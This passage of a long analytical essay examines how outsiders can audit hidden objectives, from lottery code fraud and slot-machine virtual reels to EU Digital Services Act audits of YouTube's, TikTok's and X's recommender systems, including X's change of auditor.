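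Someone who reads the code doesn't need to guess the trigger, because the condition is written there. There may be a good reason for a generator to read the clock, since the time can form part of the seed, but there is no obvious reason for it to check for three particular days of the year. A reviewer would therefore have had a good chance of catching Tipton by reading the file on the Wisconsin machines, but no chance by reading the file that MUSL submitted.

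Reviewers can also overlook errors in the code they do read. An article hosted by NIGC, the US regulator of tribal gambling, describes subtle errors in Game King 5.0, video poker software that the manufacturer IGT released in 2002. The errors "evaded laboratory testing and source code review" and remained in the software for seven years. They were accidental, and a programmer who wanted to hide something would presumably make it harder to find.

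A recommender system could have a hidden condition of this kind without anyone intending fraud. For example, a platform might use separate ranking weights for accounts less than a week old because it knows little about new users. An auditor who relied on newly created sock puppets would then never measure the weights that apply to everyone else.

### A sound generator and an uneven reel

Tipton's fraud worked because the outside firm had not examined the software that ran the draws. A laboratory can examine the software that runs a slot machine, find nothing hidden, and still miss something that matters to players.

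A traditional slot machine has three reels, each with perhaps 22 places where it can stop. If every stop is equally likely and each reel has one jackpot symbol, the chance of three jackpot symbols in a row is 1 in 22³, or 1 in 10,648. A casino that wants to offer a very large prize needs longer odds. In 1984 the inventor Inge Telnaes patented a way to get them without building bigger reels. A random number generator picks a number from a longer list, known as a virtual reel, and a table assigns each number to one of the physical stops. The designer can give some stops many numbers and others only one.

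Suppose the virtual reel has 64 numbers. The jackpot symbol gets one, the two blanks next to it get five each, and the other 19 stops share the remaining 53. When one of those two blanks lands on the payline, the player sees the jackpot symbol just above or below the line. This is a near miss, a loss that looks close to a win.

| On one reel | 22 equally likely stops | Virtual reel of 64 |
|---|---|---|
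| Jackpot symbol on the payline | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| Jackpot symbol just above or below | 9.1% | 15.6% |
| Near misses for each jackpot symbol on the line | 2 | 10 |
| Jackpot symbol visible at all | 13.6% | 17.2% |

The player therefore sees the jackpot symbol more often than on the even reel, although it lands on the payline only about a third as often as it would there. With three such reels, the chance of the jackpot is 1 in 262,144. A player who assumed all the stops were equally likely, and judged the odds by how often the symbol appeared in the window, would put the chance at about 1 in 5,300, almost fifty times too high. Telnaes wrote in his patent that it is important for a machine to seem to offer better chances of a payoff than it does.

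The random number generator in this design works correctly. Each of the 64 numbers is equally likely, successive draws are independent, and the draws would pass a chi-square test. AGCO applies its randomness rules only to the parts of a game based on chance. According to Casino Vendors' *Ask the Slot Expert*, a laboratory also checks that every winning combination can occur and that the game returns the percentage stated on its PAR sheet, the manufacturer's record of the odds. A game with uneven reels can meet both requirements.

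Some certificates cover even less of the game. The one GLI issued to the company BBstudio in 2018 applies only to the "RNG-specific requirements" of GLI's standard for online gaming. A player could learn from it that the numbers were random, but not how any game used them.

### What regulators decided about near misses

Nevada's regulators considered near misses in the late 1980s, in a case about slot machines made by the manufacturer Universal. When the generator produced a loss, the program made a second decision about which losing combination to display, favouring those that looked close to a jackpot. The Nevada Gaming Commission ruled against this method. Nevada's rules now forbid machines from making a variable secondary decision that affects the result shown to the player.

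The commission did not ban virtual reels. On a virtual reel, the random number directly determines the display, and near misses are common only because the designer assigned so many numbers to the blanks beside the jackpot symbol. Nevada requires a machine to show the outcome it drew, but lets the designer choose a set of outcomes in which near misses are frequent. A laboratory can easily apply this distinction because it depends on the order of steps in the program. Its value to players is less clear, since they can't tell which method produced the near miss they see.

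Researchers still dispute whether near misses make people play longer. The psychologist B. F. Skinner suggested in 1953 that they might. *Near Wins Prolong Gambling on a Video Lottery Terminal* (Côté, Caron and colleagues, 2003) found that people whose losses included near wins played about a third more games than people who saw none. Kassinove and Schare (2001) had students play a simulated slot machine on which 15%, 30% or 45% of the spins were near misses, and measured how long they continued once the wins stopped. The 30% group continued longest, so play did not consistently increase with the share of near misses.

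Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009) asked people how they felt after each result. Players found near misses less pleasant than other losses, yet near misses increased their desire to continue, but only when they, rather than a computer, had chosen the winning symbol.

Pisklak, Yong and Spetch were more sceptical in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (2020). They found the earlier evidence inconsistent and ran their own experiments, first with pigeons and then with people. They trained both groups to respond for rewards, then stopped the rewards to see how long each group would keep responding. Near misses did not make either group persist longer than other losses did. Laboratory studies like these use small stakes and short sessions, so they are weak evidence in either direction about someone who plays several times a week. A regulator could not say with confidence from the published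 results that the uneven reel makes people play longer.

### What the designers were aiming for

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years interviewing gamblers and slot machine designers in Las Vegas. In *Addiction by Design* (2012), she reports that the industry calls the time a player stays at a machine "time on device", and that designers try to increase it through features such as the seating, the speed of play and the frequency of small wins. Many of the heavy gamblers she met said they played to stay in what they called the zone, where they could forget everything else, rather than to win. They valued a big win mainly because it let them play for longer.

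The industry had already answered this kind of criticism in *Demystifying Slot Machines and Their Impact in the United States* (2010), a paper David Stewart wrote for the American Gaming Association. Stewart argued that the share of adults with a serious gambling problem had stayed at around 1% while slot machines spread across the country. If he is right, there is reason to doubt that the machines create many new addicts. But the stable rate is not evidence of what the designers were trying to achieve, since they could have aimed for more time on the machine whether or not the result was addiction. Schüll's evidence also does not show that every design feature works as its designer hoped, as the studies of near misses illustrate.

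A laboratory would not find this aim by reading the code. An ordinary slot machine does not estimate how long a player will stay and adjust the reels to prolong the session, and its odds are the same for everyone. Designers apply the aim when they choose the mapping and the speed of play, and casinos apply it when they decide which machines to keep on the floor. This makes it more like a platform's launch metric than a configured objective. Schüll learned about it from interviews, and Telnaes stated his own aim in a patent.

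A regulator that wanted to restrict the design could still write a rule that a laboratory could check, for example by limiting a reel to two near misses for each jackpot symbol on the payline. A reviewer could check this in minutes from the mapping table, without determining what the designer wanted. Manufacturers could comply and still try to keep people playing longer by other means, such as faster spins or more frequent small wins.

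## What auditors certify about feeds under the EU's Digital Services Act

An outsider can check whether a company follows the EU's rules for feeds, but none of those rules requires the company to publish the quantity its feed maximises. How much a yearly audit reveals about that objective therefore depends on what the auditor has to examine to check compliance.

### The duties and the audit

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires an online platform to describe the "main parameters" of its recommender systems in plain and intelligible language. The description must cover at least the criteria that matter most in deciding what a user sees, and the reasons for their relative importance. If users can choose between options, the control must be easy to reach from the feed.

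Article 38 applies only to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each of their recommender systems must offer at least one option that does not use profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to assess things like a person's interests.

Articles 34 and 35 also apply only to very large services. At least once a year, a company must assess the risks its service creates for elections, fundamental rights, public health, minors and users' mental well-being, among other things. It must consider how the design of its recommender systems affects those risks, and then take effective measures to reduce the risks. These two articles come closest to addressing what a feed optimises for. Facebook's internal findings about viral posts and misinformation would presumably have belonged in such an assessment.

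Under Article 37, a very large service must hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether it complies. It must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, and publish the report. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) compares this to bank audits, which examine how a bank monitors suspicious activity but don't review every transaction. However, platform auditors have nothing comparable to the standards for financial audits, which took decades to develop.

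The Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/436 sets the rules for these audits. The auditor grades compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments or negative, and must explain any case where it could not reach a conclusion. A single negative grade makes the overall opinion on the service negative.

The overall audit opinion is a poor guide to a service's feed. According to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), the accounting firm EY found that Google's five very large services complied with 331 of 352 audited duties in the year to May 2025, but all five received a negative overall opinion. One of YouTube's failures was that 24 of its 33 policies were not available in every official EU language. Google rightly objects that this binary standard gives an inaccurate picture. Readers who want to know about recommendations have to look up the conclusions on individual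 articles. On Article 27, EY recommended only that Google Maps name "recency" as a parameter of its community feed.

### What EY tested at YouTube

Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) contains EY's first report on the service, covering 28 August 2023 to 31 May 2024. EY gave positive opinions on all three parts of Article 27 and on Article 38.

Google's public list of main parameters had ten entries: watch history, search history, channel subscriptions, watch time, sharing, likes and dislikes, clicks, the "Not interested" and "Don't recommend" buttons, survey answers and Google activity. EY read the model documentation and code for a recommender system and found that the parameters matched the list. EY's wording suggests that it checked one system this way and relied on Google's common process for the others.

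The match is good evidence that the list describes the real system. But the system can use a parameter in two ways. It may use a user's past likes to predict how long the user will watch a video, or it may predict future likes and give them a weight in the score. Likes are a parameter in both cases, so the same ten entries could describe a feed that maximises viewing time or one that maximises satisfaction in surveys, and EY's comparison would give the same result for both.

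The reasons for the parameters' relative importance could have distinguished between these two feeds. EY verified that Google had published such reasons but does not describe checking them against the weights. EY also noted that the systems had no other user options that would point to further main parameters. This is weak evidence that the list was complete, because a company can rank by something users cannot adjust, such as expected advertising revenue.

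To test the user controls, EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after a change in settings, and concluded that the change affected the results. It made a similar comparison with profiling switched off, and read the code behind that option. These tests show that the controls affect recommendations, but not what the feed optimises for. Without anyone's viewing history, YouTube could still optimise for watch time by ranking videos by how long it expects an average person to watch them.

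EY came closer to examining what Google's models optimise for when it inspected the dashboards Google uses to monitor them. It found no significant change in performance against predefined thresholds. To set those thresholds, Google must have decided what counts as good performance, and that decision would be better evidence of its aims than the public list. EY does not name the performance measures in its account of this step.

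The opinions also allow for some failure. EY considered a problem material if a control worked for less than 95% of the period, the error rate was above 5%, or there was some other serious departure from the requirement. The period lasted 278 days, so a control could have failed for 13 days and still met the 95% threshold. For the time after its walkthrough, EY relied partly on managers' statements that nothing significant had changed and partly on Google's controls over who could alter the live system. The steps EY lists for these settings do not include recording a hash of the code, of the kind gambling regulators use.

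EY also says in the report's introductory statement that it examined only certain aspects of YouTube's algorithms and gives no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". It intends the report for Google, the Commission and the national regulator, and says YouTube's users should not rely on it.

Facebook's 2018 feed could have earned the same positive opinions. The company could have listed likes, comments, reshares and closeness to the poster as its main parameters, and an auditor would have found all four in the code. Unless the auditor had also examined the weights, the auditor would not have reported how heavily the feed favoured reshares.

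EY gave YouTube a "positive with comments" conclusion on systemic risk. EY read the company's risk assessment manual, meeting minutes and scoring criteria, and questioned managers about their reasoning. Managers said that no new feature in the period had a critical effect on risk, and EY accepted their explanations for a sample of features. It recommended that YouTube document its risk scores well enough for an auditor to reproduce them, which suggests that EY could not reproduce all of them. EY repeated the recommendation a year later, and Google says it has since acted on it.

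Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* argues that YouTube's auditor checked the company's procedure for assessing risk but did not independently judge whether YouTube had found the right risks. The delegated regulation tells auditors to analyse whether a company's measures are effective, but most of its detail concerns how the company made its assessment. Holznagel accepts that this creates some ambiguity about how far an auditor must go.

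### KPMG and TikTok's controls

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and found that auditors tested the duty to let users change their recommendations in three different ways. For YouTube, EY compared the output before and after a change. For Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the option existed and was easy to find. For TikTok, KPMG tried to establish whether the options had altered the recommender systems appropriately throughout the audit period, but reported that it could not, because it lacked the evidence to assess all the changes TikTok had made to those systems.

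The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, which tabulates the first audits' methods, records that KPMG did find the options altered the recommender appropriately. The two statements are consistent if the options worked when tested but KPMG could not vouch for the other months.

KPMG's reservation applies to any test on a single day. Suppose a "not interested" button lowers the scores of similar videos by 90% in March, and an update in April reduces the effect to 10%. The button would still be there, and its public description would still be accurate. An auditor who tested it in March would need to repeat the test to notice the difference.

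Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while the other platforms received positive ones even though their auditors faced similar difficulties. The sample covers only two audit firms and four reports, so the difference may reflect the firms' habits. If the pattern is general, a platform has a reason to prefer an auditor that looks less closely.

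They also cite an earlier study of the explanations TikTok gives for its recommendations. It found that TikTok used the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who compared such an explanation with TikTok's documentation might find that they agreed, and would have to test the running system to find that the explanation was wrong.

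### The company supplies the definitions

The DSA does not say how precisely a company must describe a main parameter, or what makes a control easily accessible. Companies therefore write their own working definitions, and auditors test compliance against them.

TikTok defined its main parameters as "broad categories of signals that inform recommender systems", namely information about users, content and interactions. A description this general is almost certain to be accurate, but an auditor who confirmed it would not learn which actions the feed favours. Under TikTok's definition, all fifteen of the actions that X's model predicts would count as interactions, so a feed that rewarded only replies would have the same main parameters as one that rewarded only reposts.

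The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that TikTok also decided that content filters, non-personalised feeds and general settings such as language did not count as options to modify these parameters. KPMG found non-compliance with this part of Article 27 and then carried out additional checks, which included asking TikTok to compare its settings with its own definitions.

Meta and EY agreed in their contract that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no instance in the Facebook report where EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. He gives the example of Facebook's option without profiling, which campaigners had criticised for not staying on after a user selected it. EY did not mention the problem. It had not determined whether Article 38 requires the choice to last, so it had no standard for judging the option on this point. This division of labour has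 continued beyond the first year. In a report on its App Store, Apple (2025) lists "defining ambiguous terms" among its own responsibilities.

Holznagel argues that auditors who work this way assess compliance with the company's reading of the law, when Article 37 requires them to assess compliance with the law itself. The auditors have some support in the delegated regulation, under which they should base their criteria on information that includes the company's benchmarks. Holznagel thinks this can refer only to compatible metrics. He concedes that audits would become more subjective if each auditor interpreted the law for itself, but he thinks the disagreement would help companies and regulators work out what the law requires.

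The Knight-Georgetown Institute would prefer regulators, platforms and civil society groups to agree on common definitions of the key terms. This is closer to how gambling regulators work and would make results comparable between platforms. Auditors don't need anyone's permission to call a definition inadequate, so Holznagel's approach could begin with the next audit.

One benefit of the current practice is that it makes the companies' definitions public. For example, Holznagel learned from the Facebook report that Meta treats a user as a "frequent" offender after seven violations in a year, and then blocks the user's content for 24 hours.

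### Why auditors hold back

EY says it withholds assurance on algorithms because digital services change quickly, equally acceptable ways of measuring them can produce materially different results, and algorithms may not always work as intended. KPMG and Deloitte make similar statements about TikTok and LinkedIn.

Holznagel calls this a white flag. He argues that auditors have a reason to test an algorithm if it may not work as intended. The delegated regulation requires such tests only if an auditor still has reasonable doubts after its other procedures. But Holznagel points out that this is a minimum, and that research, journalism and whistleblowers have given auditors plenty of grounds for doubt about recommender systems.

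The argument about measurement is stronger than Holznagel allows. There is no agreed measure of whether a feed is addictive or bad for elections, so an accounting firm that gave "reasonable assurance" on such a question would be claiming more than it could know. Many narrower questions don't have this problem. For example, an auditor could use the live weights to report whether the published reasons for the parameters' relative importance were true. EY reported that Google had not refused it access to any relevant data, so the obstacle to such a check was probably the agreed scope of the work.

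Auditors also attribute some of the largest gaps to Commission investigations. In the first round, EY gave this reason for reaching no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave it for six provisions for TikTok. Both lists included the main duties on systemic risk in Articles 34 and 35. EY argued that it could not be sure its own evidence was sufficient, because the investigation might turn up significant contrary evidence. It said that Meta had cooperated fully.

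A disclaimer of this kind is honest, and better than a positive opinion that an investigation later contradicts. But every auditor runs the risk that someone else has contrary evidence, and it can deal with this by saying what it examined and what it found. FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first year, gave negative opinions on systemic risk while the Commission was investigating the same duties. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), these opinions broke with a norm that EY, Deloitte and KPMG were trying to establish through an industry coalition, the European Contact Group. Because of that norm, the first reports on Facebook and TikTok showed whether the platforms' controls were easy to find, but not whether an independent auditor thought their ranking created risks to society.

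### Advertising to minors on TikTok

Article 28(2) of the DSA bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Auditors and academics have examined compliance with this ban in very different ways.

The auditors relied mostly on internal access to the platforms. At YouTube, EY read the code of the model that estimates users' ages and concluded that it sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", though Solarova and colleagues note that it gave no figure. At Facebook and Instagram, EY tested against Meta's definition of reasonable certainty, which was the age a user had stated. Both audits reached positive conclusions. At TikTok, KPMG gave no opinion on Article 28(1), the general duty to protect minors, because of the Commission's investigation, so TikTok's methods for determining age went unexamined. Holznagel's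 list of the provisions KPMG skipped does not include the advertising ban itself.

Some of the same researchers then tested TikTok from the outside in *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026). They used pairs of sock puppet accounts, one registered as 16 or 17 years old and the other as 20 or 21. Both accounts in a pair had the same gender and the same interest: beauty, fitness, gaming or politics. All the accounts connected through Germany in December 2025. On the first day, each account searched for videos on its topic, watched them to the end, and liked and bookmarked them. For the next ten days, it scrolled the main feed for an hour a day, treated relevant videos the same way and skipped the rest.

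An AI model then sorted the videos using three frames from each. Formal ads are those that an advertiser pays TikTok to show. Disclosed ads carry a label that the creator has added, such as "Paid partnership". Undisclosed ads promote something but have no label. Two researchers checked 113 videos by hand and agreed with the model's classification about nine times out of ten. They dropped the pair of politics accounts because the model had difficulty classifying those videos, which included a lot of AI-generated satire. The other six accounts saw 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 were ads of some kind.

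The researchers measured profiling by comparing the share of an account's ads that matched its interest with how often the same topic appeared in ads shown to the other accounts in its age group. The table combines disclosed and undisclosed ads because few were disclosed.

| Account | Formal ads on its topic | Same topic, other accounts | Other ads on its topic | Same topic, other accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
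| Beauty, 16 | 1 of 21 | 2 of 7 | 136 of 148 (92%) | 5 of 89 (6%) |
| Fitness, 17 | none shown | 1 of 28 | 40 of 45 (89%) | 10 of 192 (5%) |
| Gaming, 16 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 21 | 41 of 44 (93%) | 0 of 193 (0%) |
| Beauty, 21 | 2 of 6 | 86 of 509 (17%) | 154 of 240 (64%) | 12 of 326 (4%) |
| Fitness, 20 | 58 of 301 (19%) | 19 of 214 (9%) | 214 of 233 (92%) | 82 of 333 (25%) |
| Gaming, 21 | 49 of 208 (24%) | 28 of 307 (9%) | 82 of 93 (88%) | 4 of 473 (1%) |

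The three minors saw a total of 28 formal ads, while the three adults saw 515. Solarova and colleagues found no consistent profiling in the minors' formal ads and concluded that TikTok complies with the ban. The gaming account is a possible exception, since three of its seven formal ads were about gaming, a statistically significant difference in the researchers' test. That test is unreliable with such small numbers, and an exact calculation gives about an 8% chance of a gap at least this large. The main evidence for compliance is therefore that TikTok showed these minors so few formal ads.

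The other 237 of the 265 ads that the minors saw fall outside the ban, because the DSA counts something as an advertisement only if someone pays the platform to promote it. About nine in ten of these ads matched the minors' interests. An auditor could therefore correctly give a positive opinion on Article 28(2) without considering 89% of the ads shown to these accounts.

The pattern does not establish that TikTok's feed is optimised to sell things to teenagers. The accounts had shown a strong interest in a single topic, and a ranking system that predicts what a user will watch and like would choose more of it. Such a system would treat an unlabelled lipstick promotion like any other beauty video. The adults' feeds showed a similar pattern, as one would expect if TikTok ranks these videos like any others. The study does suggest that TikTok was removing few, if any, undisclosed ads from minors'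 feeds.

The sample was also small and artificial. The researchers used one new account for each combination of age and interest, but real teenagers have more than one interest. They gave TikTok each account's age at registration, so the results don't cover a 14-year-old who claims to be 20. Still, the study counted what TikTok showed to particular accounts, and the auditors' descriptions of their own work on the ban include no such counts.

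### The reports of late 2026

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that many auditors in the third round of reports again declined to judge areas under investigation. KPMG said it could not assess TikTok's measures on transparency, protecting minors or tools for reporting illegal content, because regulators in Brussels or Dublin were investigating them.

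Deloitte left out seven areas in its audit of Shein, the Chinese online shop. Some of these concerned Shein's duties to explain its recommender systems and let users change them, the part of the law that deals most directly with ranking. EY and KPMG had examined those duties at Facebook and TikTok in the first round of audits. Deloitte said it left the areas out because the Commission's proceedings are confidential. "We have not been able to obtain all relevant information associated with the proceedings," it wrote.

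This reason is less convincing for recommender systems than for systemic risk. The Commission may well hold evidence about Shein's effect on society that Deloitte can't see. But Deloitte would not need the Commission's files to read Shein's description of its product ranking, compare it with the code, and check whether a user's choice changes the order of the products.

FTI continued to reach conclusions, rating Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running and finding that AliExpress had not shown that its measures against illegal and unsafe products were effective enough. AliExpress had rated the risk of fraud on its platform as "very low".

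Regulators and auditors also seem to focus on different things. KPMG's comparison of the 2024/2025 audit reports found that more negative opinions concerned content moderation, such as how platforms handle complaints, than any other topic. Regulators' information requests under the DSA were mostly about systemic risk, followed by recommender systems. This may be because auditors find faults where they are easiest to document, such as a late reply to a complaint.

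On 4 December 2026, the Commission opened a call for evidence for its evaluation of the DSA, with responses due by 22 January 2027. The Brussels Times (2026) lists several of the topics, including complaint systems, codes of conduct and how the DSA interacts with other EU laws. Its list does not include the yearly audits, but academics, civil society groups and the public can respond. The Commission aims to finish the evaluation by November 2027, around the time the fourth round of audit reports should appear.

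## Who chooses and pays the auditor: X's change of auditor and an experiment in Gujarat

Under the DSA, platforms choose and pay their own auditors, and can hire a different firm the next year. X changed firms after its first audit, in which FTI Consulting found that X was failing in its duties on systemic risk. The new auditor, BDO, reached no conclusion on those duties.

### What FTI found in 2024

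FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) covers the year to 23 August 2024. FTI graded X's compliance with the duties on systemic risk even though the Commission had opened formal proceedings on them in December 2023.

FTI accepted that X had carried out a risk assessment, though X had finished it late. FTI gave a negative conclusion on Article 34(2), which requires a company to consider how its recommender systems, advertising and content moderation affect each risk. X's assessment mentioned the required topics, but FTI saw no evidence that X had examined them in a "robust and effective way". DSA Observatory reports that X also claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but did not give it to the auditor.

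One of FTI's objections was that X treated its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy purely as a safeguard. Under this policy, X leaves some borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. FTI wanted X to consider whether the policy also created risks, since the posts remain on the platform. The recommender system helps to limit the reach of these posts, so X relies on the system to reduce harm that the system might also cause.

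FTI therefore recommended that X define the purpose of its nine recommender systems, measure how accurately they work when X uses them as a safeguard, and carry out a full risk assessment of each one. These recommendations come closer to addressing what a feed optimises for than anything in EY's account of its work at YouTube. If X had written down a purpose and attached measures to it, the next auditor could have tested the ranking against those measures.

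FTI's other main negative conclusion was on Article 35, the duty to reduce the risks. When FTI asked how X knew that its safeguards worked, X's only measure was how much content that should not have been on the platform was found there, for example through user reports of posts that X's own systems had missed. This measure is hard to interpret because it can improve when there is less harmful content or when users stop reporting it. FTI also could not confirm that X had changed its algorithms in response to any of the risks.

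FTI notes that it could collect less evidence because X considered some information commercially or legally privileged. Its report is also inconsistent in places. For example, FTI states in its summary that X does not keep the documents behind its risk assessments, but formally grades that duty "no conclusion" because it could not verify whether X had kept them or had ever created them. Even so, Holznagel regards FTI's work on X as a better example than the audits that skipped duties under investigation.

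### X's reply

A company that receives recommendations from its auditor must either carry them out or explain why not. X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) shows that X carried out some and declined others. For example, X repaired a confusing contact page and expanded its help article on recommender systems. It declined to introduce stronger age checks, arguing that minors are a very small proportion of its users and that the standard FTI had suggested would involve collecting more personal data than the DSA can require a platform to collect.

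On Articles 34(2) and 35, X refused to carry out any of the recommendations and listed no alternative measures. For both articles, it said it would wait because the Commission was investigating, the meaning of the law was uncertain, and the auditor's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision.

X had reason to wait before making an expensive change that the Commission might later reject, but less reason to delay most of what FTI asked for. The Commission would be very unlikely to penalise X for assessing each recommender system separately or for recording how well its safeguards worked. X also could not know how long it would have to wait. Two years after opening its proceedings, the Commission had still not decided the part on systemic risk.

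X was right, though, that an auditor and the Commission can disagree. FTI graded X positively on researchers' access to public data and on the contents of its advertising repository, a searchable archive of the platform's ads. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, including those on researchers' access and the repository. FTI had been too lenient on both, so its negative findings on risk do not mean that it was simply a harsh auditor.

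The fine led to a separate audit, in which an independent external auditor will assess the improvements X has promised to make to the repository and researchers' access. The European Commission says X "will need to fully implement" any recommendations from that auditor, whereas in the yearly audit X could decline FTI's recommendations by filling in a box on a form.

### The same duties under BDO

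BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers the period from 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. BDO reached no conclusion on ten duties that the Commission was investigating, for the same reason other auditors had given in such cases.

| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Explain which criteria matter most in recommendations, and why (27.2) | Negative | Positive |
| Protect minors (28.1) | Negative | Positive |
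| Assess systemic risks (34.1) | Positive with comments | No conclusion |
| Consider how recommender systems affect the risks (34.2) | Negative | No conclusion |
| Keep the supporting documents (34.3) | No conclusion | Positive |
| Reduce the risks (35.1) | Negative | No conclusion |

BDO's overall opinion was negative, which is odd because BDO gave no individual duty a negative conclusion, and the rule it quotes allows an overall negative opinion only when at least one duty receives one. BDO adds that without the ten untested duties the opinion would have been "Positive with comments", which X (2025) repeats in its reply. The comments concerned 14 duties that had not come up during the period, such as responding to a crisis declared by the Commission. BDO made no recommendations.

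For the three duties that BDO graded positive, the two auditors' reasons are more informative than their grades. X changed its help article after FTI's criticism, so the better grade for explaining recommendations may reflect a real improvement. X says the update explains the signals it uses and "the (lack of) relative importance of one parameter over another". That claim is surprising, because it would be true of X's published formula only if all the weights were equal. For this duty, BDO describes questioning staff and looking at X's documentation, but not comparing the explanation with the weights.

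The grades on protecting minors are easier to compare, because X had refused to do what FTI asked. FTI objected that X accepted whatever age a user entered. BDO checked that X removes users under 13 and restricts the advertising shown to those under 18, but its published account does not cover whether X can tell who they are. BDO may have agreed with X that stronger checks would be disproportionate on a service where, by X's estimate, about 3% of users are minors. Article 28 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures, so two competent auditors could reasonably disagree about this, and a company that chooses its auditor can choose the interpretation of the law it is audited against.

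BDO's check on record-keeping looks less careful. BDO says it established that X had preserved its risk assessment for at least three years after completing it, but X completed its first assessment in September 2023, less than two years before the audit period ended. BDO presumably meant that X had arrangements to keep the documents for three years, which is a weaker finding.

### Did X want a milder auditor?

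John Albert, writing for DSA Observatory, argues that X replaced FTI with a firm it could expect to withhold its opinion. The new firm, BDO, belongs to the European Contact Group, the coalition that encourages auditors to withhold their opinions during investigations. The sequence of events fits his argument well. FTI criticised X, X rejected the criticism because of the investigation, and X then hired a firm whose industry group shared its view that auditors should hold back.

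None of this shows why X changed auditors, and X did not explain the change in its reply to BDO's report. FTI may have declined to continue, or another firm may have offered a lower price. Albert himself points out that other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically to protect the auditors' independence.

BDO's membership of the coalition is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because EY, Deloitte and KPMG, which carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits, are members too. If X had picked any of these more experienced firms, it would still have had an auditor whose coalition advised against grading duties under investigation.

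Negative opinions also became less common across all platforms, falling from 11% in the first year to 6% in the second, according to KPMG, which is itself one of the main DSA auditors. BDO graded X on 65 duties, so at the second-year average X would have received about four negative opinions. It received none, although its first report had been worse than average.

AliExpress was the only other one of the original 19 services to change auditors in the second round. Its first auditor, KPMG, reached no conclusion on systemic risk. By 2026 its auditor was FTI, which faulted the company's safeguards. AliExpress moved to a more critical auditor, the opposite of X's change, so a change of auditor does not by itself show that a company wants an easier one.

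But AliExpress was under close scrutiny from the Commission. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that in June 2025 AliExpress made binding commitments to the Commission about how it detects illegal products and traces traders. The Commission had also provisionally found it in breach of its duty to limit the spread of illegal products. AliExpress may have wanted an auditor the Commission would take seriously, or it may have failed to predict what FTI would find. Pornhub also kept FTI after an unfavourable finding, and FTI did not soften its view to keep the client, since its second finding was unfavourable too.

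Albert's explanation is plausible, and X's public refusal to act on FTI's findings makes it more so, but the evidence is far from proving it. Even if X changed auditors to save money, the system has a weakness, because the rules allowed X to dismiss a critical auditor after one year, and X's next report contained no opinion on the duties where the criticism had been most serious.

The third round has not yet settled the question. Scott and Jahangir reviewed X's 2026 risk assessment in December 2026, but they do not report who audited X, and some of the year's documents had not yet appeared. They describe a subject on which an outside opinion would be useful. X discusses AI-generated intimate images mostly as a risk from images made elsewhere, while regulators are investigating whether its own chatbot, Grok, produced them. An auditor who followed the coalition's advice might well leave this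 subject out.

### The independence rules and what they leave out

Article 37(3) requires an auditor to be independent of the platform and have no conflict of interest with it. The auditor must also have proven expertise in risk management, the necessary technical skills, and proven objectivity and professional ethics.

The article gives specific rules on independence:

- The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before the audit, and must commit not to do so in the 12 months after it.
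- It may not audit the same company under the DSA for more than ten consecutive years.
- Its fee may not depend on the result.

Under these rules, a firm can't design a platform's risk assessment and audit it a few months later, or earn a bonus for a positive opinion. But the platform still selects the auditor and decides whether to hire it again. If an audit costs €1 million a year, an auditor in its first year may hope for up to nine more contracts, worth €9 million in total. The rule on fees stops the first €1 million from depending on the audit's result, but it doesn't cover the possible €9 million in later contracts.

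The rules limit an auditor's term to ten years but set no minimum. If an auditor were appointed for a fixed term of, say, four years, and the company could neither dismiss it early nor reappoint it, it would have much less to gain by pleasing the company. It might still worry that a reputation for being difficult would lose it work from other platforms. The rules also let an auditor sell the company services unrelated to the audit, which for a large consulting firm could be worth more than the audit itself.

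Outsiders have little beyond an auditor's own word with which to check its independence. FTI declared that it had checked for conflicts of interest and had used only staff who had not worked on any X matter in the previous 12 months, although Article 37(3) applies to the whole organisation, not just the team. BDO stated that it had sold X no related services. It also assessed X's compliance with the duty to hire an independent auditor, which meant judging its own independence, and gave X a positive conclusion.

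Facebook had a similar arrangement in the United States. A 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Facebook to obtain an independent assessment of its privacy programme every two years, and Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC. PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 found that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data from an app developer. In 2019 the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook for violating the 2012 order. It also barred future assessors from relying primarily on what Facebook's managers told them.

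PwC was assessing whether a set of controls at Facebook worked as described, and it could have done that competently while missing what an app developer did with the data. The case therefore doesn't show that PwC went easy on Facebook because Facebook was paying. Neither this case nor X's change of auditor can separate the effect of the fee from the effect of a narrow assignment. To isolate the effect of how auditors are chosen and paid, someone would have to vary it at random.

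### The experiment in Gujarat

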